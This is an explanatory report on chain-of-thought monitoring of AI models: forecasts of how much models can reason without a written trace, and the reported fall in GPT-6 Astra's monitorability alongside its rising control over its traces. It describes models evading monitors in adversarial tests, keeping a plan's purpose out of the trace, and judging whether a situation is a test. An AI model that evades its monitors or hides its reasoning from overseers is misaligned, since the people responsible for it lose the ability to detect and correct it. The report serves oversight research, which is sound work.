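A monitor that reads traces can miss reasoning that a model does without writing it down. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and co-authors, June 2026) estimates how much reasoning models could do this way and how fast that amount is growing. The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, software tool use and safety-related questions. Their prompts and restrictions on the output format stopped the models from reasoning in text before answering.

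The main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. To find it, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and k sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. With a horizon of three minutes and k = 1, a model would succeed on 75% of one-minute tasks, 50% of three-minute tasks and 20% of twelve-minute tasks.

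People could use a calculator, pen and paper, but not a language model. Where the researchers had no measured times, they used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7. As a second measure of difficulty, they gave each question to OpenAI's o3-mini eight times and took the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, or about 1,500 o3-mini tokens. The time horizon had doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days, and the token horizon every 437 days. From these trends, the researchers' median forecasts are:

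| Forecast for | Human time | o3-mini tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | about 7 minutes | about 3,700 |
| 2030 | about 25 minutes | about 12,000 |

These are the easiest of the forecasts to check, because anyone can repeat the test on later models and compare the results with the predicted numbers. But the confidence interval is wide. From three minutes in April 2026, the horizon would grow to almost 10 minutes by the start of 2030 at the slow end and to more than 13 hours at the fast end. A result far from the median forecast of 25 minutes could therefore still be consistent with the estimated trend.

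The estimated doubling time is fairly robust to changes in the data. Removing any single model makes little difference, and separate estimates for different subjects range from 246 to 387 days. Using only questions with measured human times gives 349 days, but widens the interval to 166–1,883 days. The main analysis also includes very few tasks that take people more than half an hour, so properly testing a 25-minute forecast will require more long tasks.

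The figures may understate how much models can reason without writing. Reasoning models may perform below their ability when forced to answer in an unfamiliar way, and a model might also hide some of its reasoning in text that looks innocent. The figures could also overstate gains in reasoning, because some of the questions test recall and a model can improve on them just by knowing more facts. Ward and colleagues also stress that they measured how much models can reason without writing, not how much they do so in practice.

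Models have improved faster when they can use written reasoning. Their horizon on software tasks has then doubled about every 182 days, according to the earlier work by METR that inspired this study. If both trends continue, the horizon will roughly double each year without written reasoning and quadruple with it. Models would still need written reasoning for the most demanding tasks, but they could do a growing range of easier tasks without it.

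Ward and colleagues think three minutes of human-equivalent reasoning may be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They doubt it is enough for complex long-term planning, such as a model deciding to cooperate secretly with other copies of itself. Twenty-five minutes would allow considerably more. The argument that dangerous plans must appear in the trace because the model needs to write them down would then apply to fewer plans, even if training never gave models a reason to hide anything.

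## Autumn 2026: results the forecasts had not predicted

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Measurements from the previous nine months had suggested that its traces would be about as easy to monitor as those of the GPT-5 series, that it would have almost no ability to follow instructions about its traces, and that without writing a trace it would manage tasks that take a person about four minutes. All three expectations were wrong, and each actual result makes oversight harder than expected.

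### Less for a monitor to find

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with three kinds of monitor. One reads the prompt and the trace, another reads the prompt, the actions and the outputs, and a third reads everything, like the monitor OpenAI uses in practice. The score is recall, the share of misbehaviour that the monitor flags. OpenAI's earlier score, g-mean², also accounted for false alarms, so the new figures are not on the same scale as the earlier ones for the GPT-5 series. The useful comparison is with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

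OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in Astra's monitorability. Part of the decrease could be due to shorter traces, since Astra solves problems with fewer written steps and *Monitoring Monitorability* had found that longer traces are usually easier to monitor. But at most output lengths, even the monitor that read everything did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a passage quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra's traces therefore seem to reveal less than Sol's even at the same length.

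The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the results test by test and found the decline concentrated in tests of destructive actions, sabotage and health questions. Astra's traces remained almost perfectly monitorable on some other tests. GPT-5.5 had already become harder to monitor on health questions in April, so that part of the decline began before Astra.

Astra sometimes evaded its monitors in adversarial tests. OpenAI's launch announcement cites only these tests when it describes the decline, but the standard tests showed a decline too. Prompting the model to make its traces more informative did not help. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk is largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Mowshowitz objects that a model can use its trace to work through the innocent parts of a plan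 without ever stating the plan's purpose. Even a task that requires written reasoning could then leave nothing incriminating in the trace.

Less informative traces also make other safety results harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose the older model misbehaved on 1% of tasks and the monitor caught 90% of cases, while the newer one misbehaved on 0.75% and the monitor caught 60%. The monitor would flag 0.9% of tasks for the older model and 0.45% for the newer one, so flags would halve even though misbehaviour fell by only a quarter. The real distortion may be smaller, because many kinds of misbehaviour are visible in a model's actions whatever its trace contains.

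### More control over the trace

OpenAI also reported controllability at a fixed length, using traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In March, results from OpenAI had suggested that more reinforcement learning would keep controllability low. But Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, according to Tomek Korbak, who was then investigating the cause at OpenAI.

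The trend had turned before Astra, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than nine times as high as GPT-5.5. That was a larger relative increase than the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. Scoring whole traces can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose each trace has 50 sentences, and a model has the same chance of following the instruction in every one. The scores then correspond to per-sentence success rates of 92.2% for GPT-5.5, 96.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.0% for Astra. On the same assumption, Astra would follow an instruction throughout a 250-sentence trace only 8% of the time. Long traces might therefore still be hard to control, although Astra needs fewer of them.

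### Half an hour of work without a trace

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing a trace. In September it estimated the model's time horizon at about 30 minutes. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models.

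In June, Ward and colleagues published a median forecast of about 7 minutes for 2028, and the project later estimated 30 minutes for the end of the decade. Starting from GPT-5.5's three minutes in April 2026, their trend would have reached about four minutes by September, or between five and six at the fast end of its confidence interval. Taken at face value, AISI's figure puts Astra more than three years ahead of the median forecast.

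The two figures are not directly comparable, because the June forecasts combined results from 43 benchmarks in many subjects, while AISI's September estimate covers only mathematics. AISI also had limited time for testing and warned that contamination might have inflated the estimate. If Astra's training data included some of the test questions, or close copies, the model could have recalled answers instead of working them out.

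*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up from the June project, covers 37 of the original benchmarks and comes closer to a fair comparison. OpenAI doesn't let the public switch off Astra's reasoning, so the researchers set its reasoning effort to low and told it to begin its reply with the final answer. Astra did so and used no hidden reasoning tokens.

The benchmarks were too easy for Astra. It scored at least 98% on ten of them, while GPT-5.5 did so on four, and too few tasks were long enough to show where Astra would start to fail. When the researchers fitted their usual curve to the 31 short-answer benchmarks, it gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The curve was so flat that it implied Astra would succeed on about 40% of ten-hour tasks without writing anything down.

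The researchers found this implausible. They added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The estimated horizon fell to 19 minutes, and the implied success rate on ten-hour tasks fell to 13%. With only three imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 4, 8 and 16 hours, the median estimate was 43 minutes. Dropping the benchmarks that Astra had saturated gave 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards the tasks Astra did best on. Overall, the researchers judged the horizon to be 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range from 8 minutes to an hour.

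One reader objected that the fitted curve gave no reason to assume complete failure on long tasks. The researchers replied that a curve fitted to saturated tasks isn't informative either, and that Astra still does badly on some short puzzles. The assumption has much less effect on the task length at which Astra succeeds 80% of the time, which is about 60 seconds without the imaginary benchmarks and 90 seconds with them.

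The three-minute estimate of GPT-5.5's horizon was also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes that contains Astra's whole likely range. Accuracy on individual benchmarks is better evidence that something changed.

| Benchmark, answered without a trace | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
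| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Chains of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number grids) | 3% | 15% |

Across all 37 benchmarks, Astra scored an average of 19.5 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5. Several of the largest gains came on tasks where each step depends on the one before, such as following a chain of up to ten look-ups. A model should most need to write out its reasoning on such tasks. Contaminated mathematics questions could not explain the gains in other subjects, though some of those benchmarks might be contaminated too. The two models also received different prompts, but the researchers don't think this affected the results much.

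Meaningless text could also improve Astra's scores. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised its score in competition mathematics by 12.4 percentage points, a larger gain than those reported for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. But adding only the numbers from 1 to 10 lowered its score on a test of strategic reasoning by 14.2 points.

AISI had expected monitorability to decline, but more slowly than it did. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used a literature review and 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight of AI systems was likely to erode. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

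### Running the same layers again

Two days before Astra's release, the technology news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. An ordinary transformer passes the activations for each token through its layers once. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, passes them through some of the same layers several times before it predicts the next token:

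h_(j+1) = F(h_j), for j = 0, 1, …, r − 1

Here h_0 is the vector of activations that enters the loop, F is the repeated block of layers, and r is the number of passes. If the block has b layers and the rest of the network has c, the total depth is

D = c + r · b

A network with 20 ordinary layers and a block of 40 has a depth of 60 if it runs the block once and 100 if it runs it twice. The second pass reuses the block's weights. It gives the model 40 more steps of computation before each token, and none of the intermediate results appear in the text.

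A modest increase in depth can remove the need to write out steps on some tasks and make little difference on others. In the card-shuffling problem, doubling the number of rounds of pairing squares the length of the list that the network can handle, for example from 1,000 moves to a million, if it has room to hold the intermediate results. For repeated squaring with a divisor whose factors are secret, doubling the depth only doubles the number of steps the network can do, unless there is an unknown shortcut.

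In a reply quoted by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Pachocki said the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He gave no absolute depth or number of passes, but his statement rules out the design that worries safety researchers most.

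In that design, which they call neuralese, the model carries its reasoning from one token to the next as activations, without having to put it into words. The number of unwritten steps could then grow for as long as the model runs. With a fixed number of loops, the limit on unwritten steps stays the same however long the trace becomes, and any longer sequence of dependent steps still has to pass through the text. The danger is that a developer could keep raising the number of loops, since a deeper model may perform better.

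### Rival explanations

OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to greater capability. Its launch announcement cites Astra's greater control over its written reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Korbak also attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, and ruled out direct pressure on the traces and changes in architecture. He added that over several generations of models, controllability had correlated strongly with capability without a chain of thought.

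Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, reaches a similar conclusion about the architecture. He argues that a stronger model needs fewer reasoning tokens because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol was less interpretable. This accounts well for shorter traces but less well for lower monitorability at the same length, unless a more capable model also does more unwritten work per token, as the no-CoT results suggest Astra does.

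Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote in response to the first reports that Astra's architecture might be the worst single development for AI safety so far, although he thought the model still relied on written reasoning. His main concern was that OpenAI or its competitors would extend the technique until models reasoned almost entirely in their activations. Other researchers softened their criticism after Pachocki's statement. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project called the change in depth minor but still wanted companies to stop there. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not very worried by a doubling of the layers and was more concerned about where it might lead.

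These claims are partly about different things, so Greenblatt could be right that deeper loops are dangerous even if the loops in Astra did little harm. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki himself co-wrote the 2025 position paper that listed new architectures among the threats to monitoring.

Mowshowitz doubts that capability fully explains the decline because it was much larger than earlier trends implied. He suggests that recent training data may contain many discussions of how AI companies read traces, and that a model could learn from them that people read its reasoning. He also suggests that OpenAI may have unintentionally put pressure on the traces, as Anthropic did. He thinks the pattern of the decline supports this, since monitorability fell most where a model's reasoning could count against it.

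That pattern is suggestive, but it has another explanation. Many tests of misbehaviour depend on a decision that needs little reasoning, such as whether to take a forbidden action, and a model that is more capable without a chain of thought could make such decisions without writing out its reasoning. Indirect pressure is still plausible, because experiments have shown that rewarding only the output can make traces less informative.

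In *An Alien Mind*, published three days after Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki combines some of these explanations. He says monitoring is becoming less dependable for three reasons. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the line between the trace and the text they train. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at changing it. Third, better pretraining lets them do more without putting it into words. The first reason is a form of indirect pressure, so he doesn't attribute the whole trend to intelligence.

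### What OpenAI's November study separates

In November 2026 Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of how four possible causes (pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data) affect no-CoT capability and controllability, which they use as indirect measures of monitorability. A model that can do more without a written chain of thought has less need to write out its reasoning, and one that can control its chain of thought is better able to leave things out of it.

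They found that different causes affect the two measures. Lower perplexity in the base model and some architectural changes increase no-CoT capability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. Because Astra rose sharply on both measures, this finding weakens any single-cause explanation. It also counts against a general claim that architecture makes no difference, but it doesn't show that recurrent depth caused much of the change in Astra.

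Each of the four factors still combines several possible causes.

| Factor | Measure it can raise | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Lower base-model perplexity | No-CoT capability | More computing power, better data and better architecture can all lower perplexity |
| Changes in architecture | No-CoT capability | Extra depth may help directly, or by making the model better at predicting text |
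| Reinforcement learning | Controllability | The model may become better at following any instruction, or rewards on its output may also shape its trace |
| Model-generated data | Controllability | The model may imitate carefully controlled text, or learn from text about monitoring |

The third row matters most for the dispute over Astra. Both OpenAI and Mowshowitz would expect controllability to rise during reinforcement learning, OpenAI because the model is becoming more capable and Mowshowitz because training may put pressure on its traces. A developer could test these explanations by repeating the training with the same tasks but without rewards on the messages and other text that resemble the trace. If controllability still rose as much, indirect pressure from those rewards would be an unlikely cause.

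Pachocki and colleagues call no-CoT capability and controllability imperfect proxies. A model may be able to reason silently and still write its reasons down, as most models do on easy questions. But the researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers build more intelligent systems by scaling. This new forecast reverses the reassuring one that OpenAI's results had supported less than a year earlier.

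### Better prediction and silent reasoning

Lower perplexity should go with greater no-CoT capability, because much pretraining text gives a result without the working. Suppose a document reads "The school bought 17 boxes of 12 pens and gave away 58, which left 146." A model that can't do the sum in its activations might give "146" a probability of 0.01, while one that can might give it 0.9. The loss on that token, the negative logarithm of its probability, is 4.6 for the first model and 0.1 for the second. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for doing calculations that the writer left out, and perplexity falls as the model learns to do them.

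This effect can occur without reinforcement learning and without anyone rewarding concealment, so a developer can't avoid it just by keeping graders away from the traces.

In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the blogger draganover (2026) collected evidence that base-model perplexity correlates strongly with the finished models' capability without chain-of-thought reasoning. The blogger urges all frontier developers to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done, and argues that changes in architecture, such as Astra's reported loops, can raise this capability further.

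The evidence for that further effect is how far Astra lies above the trend. This report's only figures for that distance come from Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, so they may be unreliable. OpenAI fitted its own trend line to a set of models that included Astra, and Astra appears to lie close to that line. When draganover fitted the line to earlier models only, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark.

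Including a new model in the fit can hide a large departure from the trend. Suppose four models, equally spaced on a scale of predictive ability, have no-CoT horizons of 15 seconds, 30 seconds, 1 minute and 2 minutes. The trend predicts 4 minutes for the next model, but it reaches 32 minutes, eight times as much. If we fit a new straight line to the logarithms of all five horizons, the line predicts about 14 minutes for that model. The model now appears to exceed the trend by a factor of only 2.3, because its own result raised the line.

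If Astra departs from the earlier trend, then lower perplexity alone doesn't explain its no-CoT capability. Recurrent depth still might not explain the rest, because Astra also differs from its predecessors in its training data and reinforcement learning, and contamination could have raised its scores on some benchmarks. The clearest test would compare two models with the same perplexity and the same later training, only one of which has loops.

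If both relationships hold, freezing the number of loops would not stop no-CoT capability from growing, because better pretraining would still increase it. Developers would have to make traces more informative in some other way, perhaps with a reward like the one Bakker and Anwar tested, or rely more on monitoring actions and activations. OpenAI has promised not to accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it has not given a number for that limit.
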